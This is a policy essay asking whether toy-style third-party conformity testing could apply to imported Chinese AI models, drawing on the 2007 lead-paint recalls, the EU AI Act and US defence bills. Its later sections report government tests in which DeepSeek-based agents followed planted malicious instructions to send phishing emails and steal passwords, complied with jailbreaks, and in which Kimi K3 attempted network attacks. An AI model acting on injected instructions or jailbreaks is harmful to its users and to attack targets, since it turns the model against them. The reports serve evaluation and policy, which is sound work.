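# Whether Third-Party Conformity Testing Could Work for Imported AI Models

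## How imported goods are checked, and how AI models arrive from abroad

In third-party conformity testing, an independent laboratory checks a product against a written requirement before anyone may sell it. Governments apply it to toys, electrical equipment, medical devices and other goods that can hurt people. It matters most for imports, because domestic inspectors cannot reach foreign factories. American companies now use Chinese AI models for customer support, programming and food delivery, and no federal law requires anyone to test those models first. Whether conformity testing could extend to AI models depends on how it works for goods, and the clearest example in the United States is toys.

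### The toy recalls of 2007

In 2007 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that regulates toys and most other consumer goods, announced 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, up from 152 the year before. Lead accounted for the overwhelming majority of the toy recalls, and almost all of the recalled toys came from Chinese factories, according to *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009). Lead harms the developing brain, and since 1978 a federal rule had banned toy paint with more than 0.06 percent lead by weight (600 parts per million). The toy industry knew the hazard and the rule was long established, so the weak point was checking whether toys complied.

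The first lead recall of 2007 covered toy trucks, helicopters and soldiers sold under the brand name Elite Operations, whose paint contained 5,000 parts per million of lead. By December there had been 42 such recalls, covering nearly 6 million toys, according to Schmidt's *Face to Face with Toy Safety* (2008). One of the largest, announced on August 2 in CPSC's *Fisher-Price Recalls Licensed Character Toys Due To Lead Poisoning Hazard* (2007), covered about 967,000 Sesame Street, Dora the Explorer and other figures. The factory had made them between April 19 and July 6, and shops had sold them since May, Claims Journal (2007) reported, so some reached children within weeks of being made. Fisher-Price and its parent company Mattel had imported up to 2 million toys over the lead limit. They later agreed to pay a penalty of a little over a dollar a toy, according to CPSC's *Mattel, Fisher-Price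 to Pay $2.3 Million Civil Penalty* (2009), but denied knowingly breaking the law.

These companies did have tests, but Schmidt found that American importers had come to rely on results from their foreign suppliers. Mattel's chief executive told Congress that a few vendors had circumvented the company's procedures, "either deliberately or out of carelessness". The government could not make up for these weaknesses. A consumer group counted 15 CPSC inspectors for some 300 American ports. Nancy Nord, then the agency's acting chairman, told the Senate in June 2007, "We don't test every product, no" (*Senate Hearing 110-261*).

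Sales figures only partly support the view that the market punishes careless firms enough to make a legal requirement unnecessary. Types of toy involved in a recall did lose sales that Christmas. But Freedman and colleagues estimated that manufacturers of infant and preschool toys with no recalls also sold about 25 percent less than in earlier years, and large firms with recalls seemed able to offset some of the loss in their other product lines. Careful makers lost sales because of careless ones, which is a fair argument for a rule that binds every firm.

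Such a rule became law in August 2008, in the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA). According to the text on GovInfo, a children's product covered by a safety rule must go through third-party testing before anyone imports or distributes it. The Consumer Federation of America (2018) counted 107 toy recalls in 2007 and 15 in 2017, and credited the drop largely to the toy standard and its testing requirement. (The figure of 107 is lower than 276 because it excludes other children's products.) These counts do not isolate the effect of testing, because the same Act also tightened the lead limit and raised penalties, and Mattel had already announced in the summer of 2007 that it would test every batch of toys instead of a random selection (The Washington Times, 2007). Recall counts also depend on how hard an agency looks for unsafe products.

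### One painted toy, from rule to recall

All this checking is called conformity assessment, which means showing that a product meets a stated requirement. Testing, inspection and certification are all ways to do it. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's national accreditation body, sets out the international vocabulary. An assessment is first-party if the maker does it, second-party if a buyer or someone else with an interest in using the product does it, and third-party if someone independent of both does it. By these definitions, the toy trade before 2008 relied mostly on first-party tests by factories and second-party checks by brands such as Mattel.

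Checks on a red-painted toy locomotive made in China for sale in the United States start from a rule, in this case the limit on lead in paint. Every later check tests only for what the rule covers. In 2007 the rule covered paint but not vinyl, so shops could legally sell a vinyl card game in which the Ecology Center, an environmental group in Michigan, found 3,056 parts per million of lead, five times the paint limit. Schmidt explained that the CPSC would recall a vinyl toy over lead only if it expected a child to swallow at least 175 micrograms a day.

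The maker or importer then sends samples of the locomotive to a laboratory accepted by the CPSC, where testing should catch any breach of the rules. The agency has accepted more than 600 laboratories worldwide, according to CPSC's *Third Party Testing Guidance*. It accepts them rule by rule, so a toy may need one laboratory to measure lead and another to check for parts that a child could choke on. A firm may also have the red paint tested separately and rely on that result for the finished toy, if it takes due care. When the factory makes a material change, such as switching to another paint, the affected part needs a new test and the toy needs a new certificate. Toys in continuous production also need periodic tests to catch gradual, unannounced changes in materials.

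A laboratory can be incompetent, or too eager to please the client who pays it. Accreditation is meant to catch both problems. It is an authority's formal recognition that a laboratory is competent to run particular tests, and that it is impartial and consistent in its work. In effect, it is a conformity assessment of the laboratory itself. The CPSIA also required the CPSC to set rules for periodic audits of the laboratories (Justia, *2012 US Code*, 2012).

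If the locomotive passes, a company must sign a certificate for it. The importer, which the law holds responsible for bringing the toy into the market, signs for an imported toy, and the manufacturer signs for a domestic one. The laboratory signs only its own test report. This can confuse readers of the international standards, where only accredited third parties can certify, which is also how Kuch and Kirmes use the word. The American toy certificate is closer to a seller's declaration based on someone else's test. Its seven required elements include the applicable rules, the laboratory, the date and place of manufacture, and the name of whoever keeps the test records. The CPSC says the description of the toy must be detailed enough to match the certificate to each product it covers "and no others", so that companies can't use a tested toy's certificate for an untested one.

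At the border, officials can examine the goods and compare the shipment with its certificate, which importers of most regulated goods have had to file electronically since July 2026. After the recalls, the CPSC planned to buy ten hand-held X-ray devices, at roughly $30,000 each, that show a product's chemical content on the spot. But there are so few inspectors for so many ports that a border check is better suited to finding missing or mismatched papers than to finding lead.

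The last check is market surveillance, which covers products already on sale or in use. CPSC staff follow up reports of injury and also buy and test products on their own initiative, as Nord told the U.S. Senate. If they find a breach, the agency usually negotiates a recall with the company, after which nobody may sell the product. Surveillance is meant to catch products that got past the earlier checks, but it tends to come late. Freedman and colleagues noted that 78 percent of the toys in the 2007 recalls were no longer on active sale when the recall came, so they were already in people's homes or had been thrown away.

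### What an AI model is

The AI models discussed here are mostly language models, which take in text and produce text. Each is stored as one or more files containing billions of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which a program has the model predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this a vast number of times. Engineers do not write the resulting behaviour as rules, and nobody can reliably work out what a model will do by reading its weights. This is why Kuch and Kirmes class these models as "black-box" models.

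Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. It changes the weights, producing a derivative of the original model. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, two Airbnb engineers, Gibson and Elmalaha, describe fine-tuning a small language model to screen content for breaches of Airbnb's policy on transparent pricing. On 10,000 test examples, it matched the quality of the largest commercial models, answered in under a tenth of a second and cost about a hundredth as much to run. Savings of this size explain much of the appeal of models that a company can alter.

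The same comparison included both main ways to use a model. Some of the models were open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. The engineers ran these themselves on a single graphics processor. The others were hosted on the vendors' servers, where the weights stayed. Airbnb's software sent each question to them over the internet through an API, an interface between programs, and received an answer. A company can keep an open-weight model unchanged for years, while customers of a hosted model get whatever version the provider is running that day.

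An AI model usually reaches customers together with instructions, databases and ordinary software. Kuch and Kirmes list the data, the model, the software and the hardware as separate objects that need different kinds of assessment. In this respect, a model is more like the red paint on a toy locomotive than the locomotive itself. Testers can check the model alone, as toy law permits for paint, but the test won't show what happens once a company builds something with it.

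### Three ways into the country

A foreign model can arrive as a downloaded file, and Airbnb is the best-documented American example. The company uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had said publicly that it chose Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". Two House committee chairmen quoted that remark against it in *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House Select Committee on China). The select committee and the House Committee on Homeland Security released the resulting report on November 20, 2026. According to Constantin's (2026) account of the report, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, one customised Qwen model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a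 day. The report is the work of the two chairmen, both Republicans who want to restrict the use of such models, but these figures come from Airbnb.

Airbnb's use of Chinese models looks very little like importing goods. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs the models on servers in the United States, and has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none of them. The committees accept that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. The model file still carries the behaviour it acquired in Alibaba's training, along with any changes made by Airbnb's own fine-tuning.

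Like Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash uses Chinese models. It told the committees that it had made substantial use of 25 families of them, which it defined as at least $5,000 in running costs for each. Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models, according to the House report, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one file can serve millions of people or never be opened, but spending figures are a worse one because the files are free.

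A model can also arrive as a service. The weights stay on a computer abroad, and only the customer's questions and the model's answers cross the border. House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) named "API-accessible" systems alongside open-weight ones, from developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. With a service, the user's data leaves the country, and a laboratory would have to test the model through the same interface as any customer, unless the provider offered more access. A developer may publish a model's weights and also sell access to the same model on its own servers, but the American user's exposure differs a good deal between the two.

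Imported models are least visible when they arrive inside a domestic product. Cursor, a popular tool for writing software, comes from the American company Anysphere, which SpaceX bought in August 2026. Its flagship model, Composer 2, carries Cursor's own brand, but Anysphere built it by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in China, on code. The public learned of the Chinese base only after an outside developer identified it, though Anysphere's technical report does name Kimi as the starting point. The chairmen wrote in the foreword to the House Committee on Homeland Security report that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". Toy law covers the equivalent case of an American toy with foreign paint by requiring the domestic manufacturer to certify the finished toy, just as an importer would.

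Buyers could run their own checks, as DoorDash's engineers did when they evaluated models before the company approved them. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thinks such second-party assessment is not enough. He told Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". The toy recalls lend his prediction some weight, but a company that answers to its customers for a bad support agent also has reasons to look closely at what it deploys.

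### What product testing takes for granted

The chain for toys works, to the extent that it does, because four things are true of toys. The first is that they are stable. Dry paint has the same lead content in the shop as it had in the laboratory, and a factory's switch to a different paint is a definite event that can trigger a new test. A file of model weights is at least as stable as paint if nobody alters it, but few companies leave it unaltered. The Qwen models that answer Airbnb's guests are not quite the ones Alibaba published, and the provider of a hosted model can swap the weights overnight.

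Testing also assumes that the few items a laboratory examines represent the many thousands it doesn't. This assumption can fail even for toys. CPSC's *Mattel Recalls Various Barbie Accessory Toys* records lead paint on the cat in one playset, the dog in another and a purse in a third. A tester who scraped only the doll's furniture would have passed all three. AI models avoid part of this problem because digital copies are exact, and a short calculation on the files shows whether two of them match. But a model may behave well on the questions in a test and badly on others, and a test can try only some thousands of questions, while Airbnb's assistant alone handles 80,000 conversations a day. According to the House report, the behaviour of Chinese models in particular can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

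The hazard also has to be measurable. The amount of lead in paint can be expressed as a number, and two competent laboratories should get nearly the same one. Kuch and Kirmes argue that the procedures for certifying AI are largely in place already but the measures are missing. For example, there is no agreed threshold at which a model counts as "robust", and no standard way to determine it. For black-box models, they fall back on auditing how the organisation manages its AI, which gives much less direct assurance. Such measures may still be defined. The lead limit looks objective now, but in 2008 people were still arguing over whether children chew vinyl, and pediatricians wanted a limit of 40 parts per million when the law allowed 600.

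The last assumption is that someone within the law's reach will be held responsible for the product. Mattel could not escape its penalty by blaming a paint supplier in China. According to a statement on the 2007 Senate bill in the Senate Commerce Committee's files, a company that brings goods into the country "cannot shift the blame" to a supplier thousands of miles away. Toy law can apply this principle because there is always a firm that ordered the goods and signed for them. By contrast, Alibaba sold Airbnb nothing and signed no agreement with it. Airbnb is in San Francisco, where US law can reach it, but it did not train Qwen and has no contract under which it could ask Alibaba how the training was done.

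## Deciding who answers for an imported model

Product law mostly holds importers responsible because foreign manufacturers are hard to reach. An American court order has little effect on a factory with no property in the United States, and a small supplier in trouble can close and reopen under another name. Congress therefore defined a manufacturer in the Consumer Product Safety Act, the main statute that the CPSC enforces, as anyone who makes or imports a consumer product, so an importer has roughly the same duties as a domestic factory.

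Holding a toy importer responsible is reasonable as well as convenient. The importer chooses its suppliers, can make a passed test a condition of payment and can turn back a bad shipment. Its warehouse and bank account are within reach of a court, and its margin on each toy can cover the cost of testing. But nearly all of this depends on buying and selling goods, and a company that downloads a free model hasn't bought it from anyone.

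### What an importer holds, signs and pays for

According to CPSC, the certificate for an imported toy must give the importer's name, postal address and telephone number, and the dates and places of testing. The certificate and the laboratory's reports must be in English. The person who keeps the reports may work for another firm, but the importer remains responsible for getting them to the agency on request. An importer that relies on an exemption from testing must still issue a certificate and name the exemption on it. Federal rules require the importer to keep its records for five years.

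The importer also pays the laboratory, directly or through the price of the toy. If it learns that a toy breaks a safety rule, it must tell the CPSC within 24 hours. A recall can require it to repair, replace or refund what it sold, and it can also face a penalty such as Mattel's. To take on this role, the importer needs a sample, a supplier who will answer questions, and enough money for its signature to be a credible guarantee, but it doesn't need to know any paint chemistry.

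### What Europe asks of importers and representatives

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adapts this arrangement to AI. The amended text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) covers importers, the authorised representatives of foreign developers, and companies abroad if people in the Union use their systems' output. An AI system here means a working application, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models, such as Qwen, that companies use to build these applications.

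Article 23 sets out the importer's duties for "high-risk" systems only, such as hiring tools and AI safety components in lifts. Before putting such a system on the market, the importer must check that the foreign provider has carried out the conformity assessment, written the technical documentation, applied the CE mark (the European label of conformity) and appointed a representative. The importer must add its own name and address, and hold back any system it has reason to think breaks the rules. It must also keep the provider's declaration, the instructions and any certificate for ten years. These duties mostly involve checking paperwork, and Article 23 does not require the importer to test the system.

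An authorised representative is a person or company in the EU that a foreign provider appoints by written mandate. Under Article 22, the representative for a high-risk system verifies that the required documents exist, keeps them for ten years and hands them to the authorities on request. Article 54 creates a similar role for general-purpose models and lets the EU's AI Office deal with the representative instead of the provider. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why.

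Many Chinese open-weight models can avoid Article 54's requirement. A developer needs no representative if it publishes the weights, with information on the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model that uses 32 billion weights for each token and learned from 15 trillion tokens would have needed 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion, or about 2.9 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a third of the threshold, so a capable model of this size could enter Europe with no local representative unless the European Commission classified it as a systemic risk on other grounds.

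In December 2026, Article 54 applies but Articles 22 and 23 do not. Under the European Union's *Article 113, EU AI Act* (2024), the chapter on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, except for its article on fines, which took effect a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the chapter took effect have until August 2027 to comply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendments of July 2026 did not change these duties. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, including those for importers, to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. Systems on the market before those dates don't have to meet the new rules unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must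 comply by August 2030.

### Why a download has no importer

Every commercial shipment of toys has an importer of record, the party that files the customs papers. When an engineer downloads Qwen, there are no customs papers and no invoice. According to Bot Mutiny, neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. Under European law, Alibaba can owe duties merely for uploading Qwen, because supplying a model for free in the course of business counts as placing it on the market. But the EU AI Act defines importers only for AI systems, so a bare model has none, and the open-source exemption may also remove the requirement for an authorised representative.

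It is easier to assign responsibility for a model hosted abroad, because the provider has a contract with each paying customer and revenue to lose. A government could require the provider to appoint a local representative before accepting those payments. The customer would be a poor choice for the role of importer, since it sees only the model's inputs and outputs and cannot stop the provider from changing the weights.

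By the logic of toy law, an American company such as Anysphere counts as the manufacturer when it sells a product with a foreign model inside. The difficulty is finding out that the product contains a foreign model to declare. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy but that "much of that use is hard to track".

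### Four candidates for the role

The closest equivalent to a port for imported models is a download platform. The largest, Hugging Face, is an American company. It can see which account uploaded a file, what the uploader wrote about it and how often people downloaded it, but not what they did with it afterwards. It can remove a file for everyone at once, but it cannot retrieve copies, and users can turn to Alibaba's platform, ModelScope, or share the file privately. Cost is the larger obstacle, because Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, many from researchers and hobbyists, and earns nothing on most downloads. If it had to pay for a laboratory test of every foreign upload, it would probably stop accepting foreign uploads.

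Regulators have some precedent for making a platform answer for other people's goods. In 2024 the CPSC ruled that Amazon was the legal distributor of products that outside sellers kept in its warehouses, and therefore had recall duties for them. (Amazon challenged the ruling in court.) But Amazon held those goods and took a fee on each sale.

Whether a cloud host should answer for a model depends largely on what the host sells. A company that only rents out computers does not normally know which model files its customers load, and many customers would object if it looked. The large American cloud companies have also sold access to ready-made models from a catalogue, including Chinese ones. In that case the host has chosen the model, knows the exact version, collects a fee for its use and can withdraw it from every customer at once. The host is effectively an importer, and it can spread the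 cost of one test over many customers. A rule that covered only hosts would still miss companies that run models on their own machines. This can take little hardware, since the models that Airbnb's engineers ran themselves needed only a single graphics processor.

The company that deploys a model knows things that nobody else does, such as what the model is for, which data it can reach and what customers have been told about it. It can also switch the model off. But it can't find out how the developer trained the model unless the developer cooperates. Section 1634 of the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026), the defence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027, has the same limit. As the Armed Services Committee reported it in June, the section would make certain large AI contractors report on the security of models they use, even if another company developed them. The Secretary of Defense could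 require the contractor to get the information from that developer, but the contractor can count on an answer only if it has a supply agreement.

Testing by each deployer would also be wasteful. Thousands of companies would pay for nearly the same examination of Qwen, and DoorDash would need tests for 25 families of models. A cheaper arrangement could follow toy law's treatment of paint. One accredited laboratory would test the base model, and deployers would rely on the result and run a smaller test of whatever they built on it. Someone would still have to pay for the shared test, and each deployer would prefer to leave that to others.

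Some deployers are also too small to fix problems afterwards. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China recall that American phone carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE after a congressional warning in 2012, because the equipment was cheap and worked. Taxpayers later paid billions of dollars to remove it.

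The developer's local representative could know the most about a model, because the developer can give it training records that no test would reveal. But it can do little to stop the model from being used, since it does not control the weights. Keeping an office and paperwork is cheap compared with testing, but the developer has to be willing to appoint a representative. A company that sells hosted access has a reason to do so. A laboratory that gives its weights away can decline, and shutting it out of the market will not stop people from downloading the weights.

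The deployer is therefore the best default for downloaded weights. There is always a deployer, a domestic court can reach it, and it can stop the harm. Where a cloud company sells the model from a catalogue, the duty to have the model itself tested fits the host better, and a foreign hosted service should have a representative. Platforms could reasonably keep records of where files came from and take down any that an authority has found dangerous. Deployers can fairly complain that the default makes a small start-up answer for training it can neither inspect nor change. Toy importers have a similar problem with distant factories, but they can enforce a contract or change suppliers, while a deployer can only change models.

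### When an altered model still counts as foreign

Companies often alter the files they download, so any rule for importers has to say when an altered model is still the foreign one. Section 1651 of the U.S. Senate bill offers a definition. A derivative model is one whose weights, parameters or training outputs come "in whole or in material part" from another model. The section names four ways to make one:

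- Fine-tuning is the further training that Airbnb gave its Qwen models.
- Quantization stores each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the file smaller.
- Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another.
- Merging combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them.

The section also covers "any other adaptation technique". It is meant to widen an existing purchasing ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the current law, which prohibits the Defense Department from using or acquiring covered AI, including systems from DeepSeek and High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek. The bill would add Alibaba, Moonshot AI and eight other Chinese developers by name, along with derivatives of their models. It would also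 count the maker of a derivative as a "covered artificial intelligence company". On that wording, the American companies Anysphere and Airbnb would both qualify.

The definition is broad and gives no measure of a "material part". The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models give an indicative threshold for the related question of when a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The threshold is a third of the computing used to train the original, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. A low threshold for derivatives would cover models that learned from a few thousand outputs from Chinese models among trillions of words, while a high one would exempt most fine-tuned models.

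Distillation is the hardest case because the new model may contain none of the original's weights. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If that extraction was distillation, some Chinese models are American derivatives under the Senate's definition. Knowing which model another was derived from can help testers decide where to look for inherited faults, but it is weak evidence that a fault exists.

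### How to trace a model's ancestry

An examiner who has both models' weights can often establish whether one model was derived from the other. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights by amounts that are small compared with the weights themselves. The examiner can calculate the correlation between a table of weights in one model and the same table in the other, which will be close to 1 for an original and its fine-tuned copy and should be close to zero for models trained independently. In a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, chance alone would typically give a correlation of around 1/√16,800,000, or 0.0002. Moderate quantization rounds the numbers but preserves most of the correlation.

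A seller can disguise a copied model by reordering its internal units. If the seller does this consistently, the model's answers stay the same but a simple comparison of its weights with the original's fails, so the examiner must first match up the units. If the seller instead distills the original, by training a new model on its outputs, the weights carry no trace of the copying and the examiner has to compare answers. That is weaker evidence, because models trained on similar text tend to resemble each other anyway. An outsider also has only the answers to compare when the seller keeps the weights on its own servers.

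Making sellers declare what they used would be simpler. Section 1652 of the U.S. Senate bill would require a bill of materials, which is a list of a product's parts, from every contractor that sells the Defense Department goods or services using AI. For each model, the contractor would have to list the name, version, supplier, origin, lineage, licence and "integrity reference". The integrity reference could be a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The contractor would also have to list the registry the model came from, the other software it depends on, and what any AI agents can read, write or execute. Contractors would submit the list in machine-readable form before winning a contract, and would have to deliver an updated copy within 48 hours of a request.

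When someone discovers a flaw in a model, a buyer can use such a list to find every system that contains that model. Smalley reported that the House committees also want an AI bill of materials, along with a standard for where models come from. A bill of materials costs far less than testing, but it contains no evidence that a model is safe, and its accuracy depends on the seller. Even an honest seller may not know a model's full lineage if the model was already altered when the seller bought it. Auditors could check doubtful entries by comparing weights.

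### A worked example

Suppose Harrow Software, an invented company in Ohio, downloads a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, the file takes up 64 gigabytes. Harrow fine-tunes the model on 50,000 old job applications and quantizes it to 4 bits per weight, which reduces the file to about 16 gigabytes. It then sells the model to employers as HarrowRank, without mentioning Qwen in its advertising. The new file's hash is unrelated to the original's.

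Under the logic of toy law, Harrow is the manufacturer and must sign for the finished product. It could cite an accredited test of Qwen if one existed, but that test would cover the model before Harrow altered it twice. An accurate bill of materials would name Harrow as the supplier and Alibaba's Qwen as the base model, list the fine-tuning and quantization, and give hashes for both files. Under Section 1651, HarrowRank would be a derivative twice over, and Harrow would become a covered company.

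If Harrow sells the program in Germany, it is the provider of a high-risk system, because it sells a hiring tool under its own name. From December 2, 2027, it would need a European representative, and a German company that brought the product to market would have an importer's duties. Article 25 of the AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its components. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. On a plain reading, Harrow therefore needs an agreement with Alibaba, with which it has never dealt. The European Union amendments of July 2026 added fines for breaking this rule.

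Suppose an employer finds that HarrowRank marks down applicants who attended certain universities. Harrow can withdraw the program and refund its customers. It can also search its 50,000 job applications for the cause, but Alibaba holds the records of Qwen's training. If the fault came from Qwen, other hiring tools built on the same file may have it too, and companies that kept no record of which model they used will not know to check.

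## Writing a requirement that a laboratory can test

A toy importer's certificate has a definite meaning because it cites a rule that a laboratory can check the toy against. Nobody could yet sign a comparable certificate for Qwen, because no American rule sets a score that an AI model must reach or specifies which test to use.

### How the lead limit works

According to CPSC, US law allows up to 100 parts per million of lead in any part of a children's product that a child can reach. The limit for paint is 90 parts per million. CPSC's *Lead in Paint* defines paint as a material that dries to a solid film when spread thinly on a surface, so the paint limit does not cover ceramic glaze. The general limit also has exceptions, such as 300 parts per million for the metal parts of bicycles. Certain unfinished engineered woods need no test, but the firm may still be responsible for any lead above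 the limit.

The laboratory also needs a method. Under CPSC's *Standard Operating Procedure for Determining Total Lead (Pb) in Nonmetal Children's Products* (2012), the chemist cuts a plastic part into small pieces, weighs out 150 milligrams, dissolves them in nitric acid at 200°C or more and dilutes the liquid to 50 millilitres. An instrument then heats the liquid until the lead atoms give off light, and measures that light. The lead content of the plastic, in percent, is 0.10 × c × d / w, where c is the concentration of lead in the liquid in parts per million, d is the liquid's volume in millilitres and w is the weight of the plastic in milligrams. A reading of 0.3 parts per million gives 0.10 × 0.3 × 50 / 150 = 0.01 percent, or 100 parts per million, which is the limit.

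Much of the procedure deals with errors. The chemist tests a blank with no plastic in it, to detect contamination, and a reference material whose lead content is known. If the result for the reference material is more than 20 percent off, something is wrong with the method. X-ray readings are quicker but less precise, so readings close to the limit are inconclusive. For glass, a reading of 65 parts per million with an uncertainty of 10 is inconclusive because the true value could be 75, and the laboratory has to dissolve a sample instead.

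Congress lowered the general limit on lead in children's products in steps. The limit was 600 parts per million from February 2009 and 300 from that August. The Consumer Product Safety Commission explained at the time that it would fall to 100 in August 2011 unless the agency found that manufacturers could not technically achieve it. The limit was therefore based partly on what manufacturers could achieve. A first rule for AI models could also start with a loose limit and a date for tightening it.

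### Five hazards to measure separately

Lead content is a single quantity, but a model can be dangerous in several unrelated ways. Averaging the results would let a good result on one hazard hide a bad result on another, so at least five hazards need their own tests.

| Hazard | What a laboratory could measure | Reassuring result |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Share of cyberattack or weapons-related tasks that the model completes when testers try to get the most out of it | Low |
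| Resistance to misuse | Share of harmful requests that it refuses, and of planted instructions that it ignores | High |
| Security of the code it writes | Known security flaws per hundred programming tasks | Low |
| Political slant | Share of answers that repeat a government's false or misleading claims | Low in every language |
| Data handling | Where users' data goes and who can read it | No undeclared transfers |

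A requirement on the security of the code a model writes is probably the closest to a limit on lead, because testers can count flaws with existing tools. In 2025, the security company Veracode tested code from more than 100 models this way and found a known type of flaw in about 45 percent of the programming tasks. Tests of programming ability usually measure whether the code works, not whether it is secure.

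The same model could pass a data-handling requirement as a download and fail it as an app. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a privately run open-weight model returns no data to its developer, while the House Select Committee on China's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) concluded that the DeepSeek app sends data back to China. A laboratory can watch the network traffic of a downloaded model, but for a hosted one it would need to inspect the provider's servers and contracts.

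### What the US government found in DeepSeek's models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has done most of the public government testing of Chinese models. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

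In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these results on misuse and slant:

- **Hijacking.** CAISI let the models act as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email, and gave them material containing malicious instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading US models to follow the instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
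- **Jailbreaking.** A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the US models.
- **Political slant.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did.

The slant test used 190 open questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, put DeepSeek's slant at 5 percent when the questions were in English and 12 percent when they were in Chinese. For a later Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured about 7 percent in English and 26 percent in Chinese. A rule that required testing only in English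 would miss most of the slant that a Chinese-speaking customer in California would see.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The results are good evidence that these three models were easy to subvert, but weak evidence about foreign models in general. Less than a year later, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 31 publicly known hijacking attacks. None worked, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A rule based on test results, unlike one based on nationality, would treat GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models differently.

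### What two governments found in Kimi K3

In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested the hacking ability of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and published the results a week after the model's release. They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the percentage of milestones the model reaches, from crashing the program to taking it over.

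*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and GLM-5.2 24.4 percent, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 percent. The most serious milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached it in none of 41 tasks, while the best models reached it in an average of 20.

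The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some respects, since it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

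A score of 32 against 76 is good news for anyone worried about criminals downloading the model, though not for a company that wants help finding flaws in its own software. It isn't fully reassuring, because a model can do damage without matching the best models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

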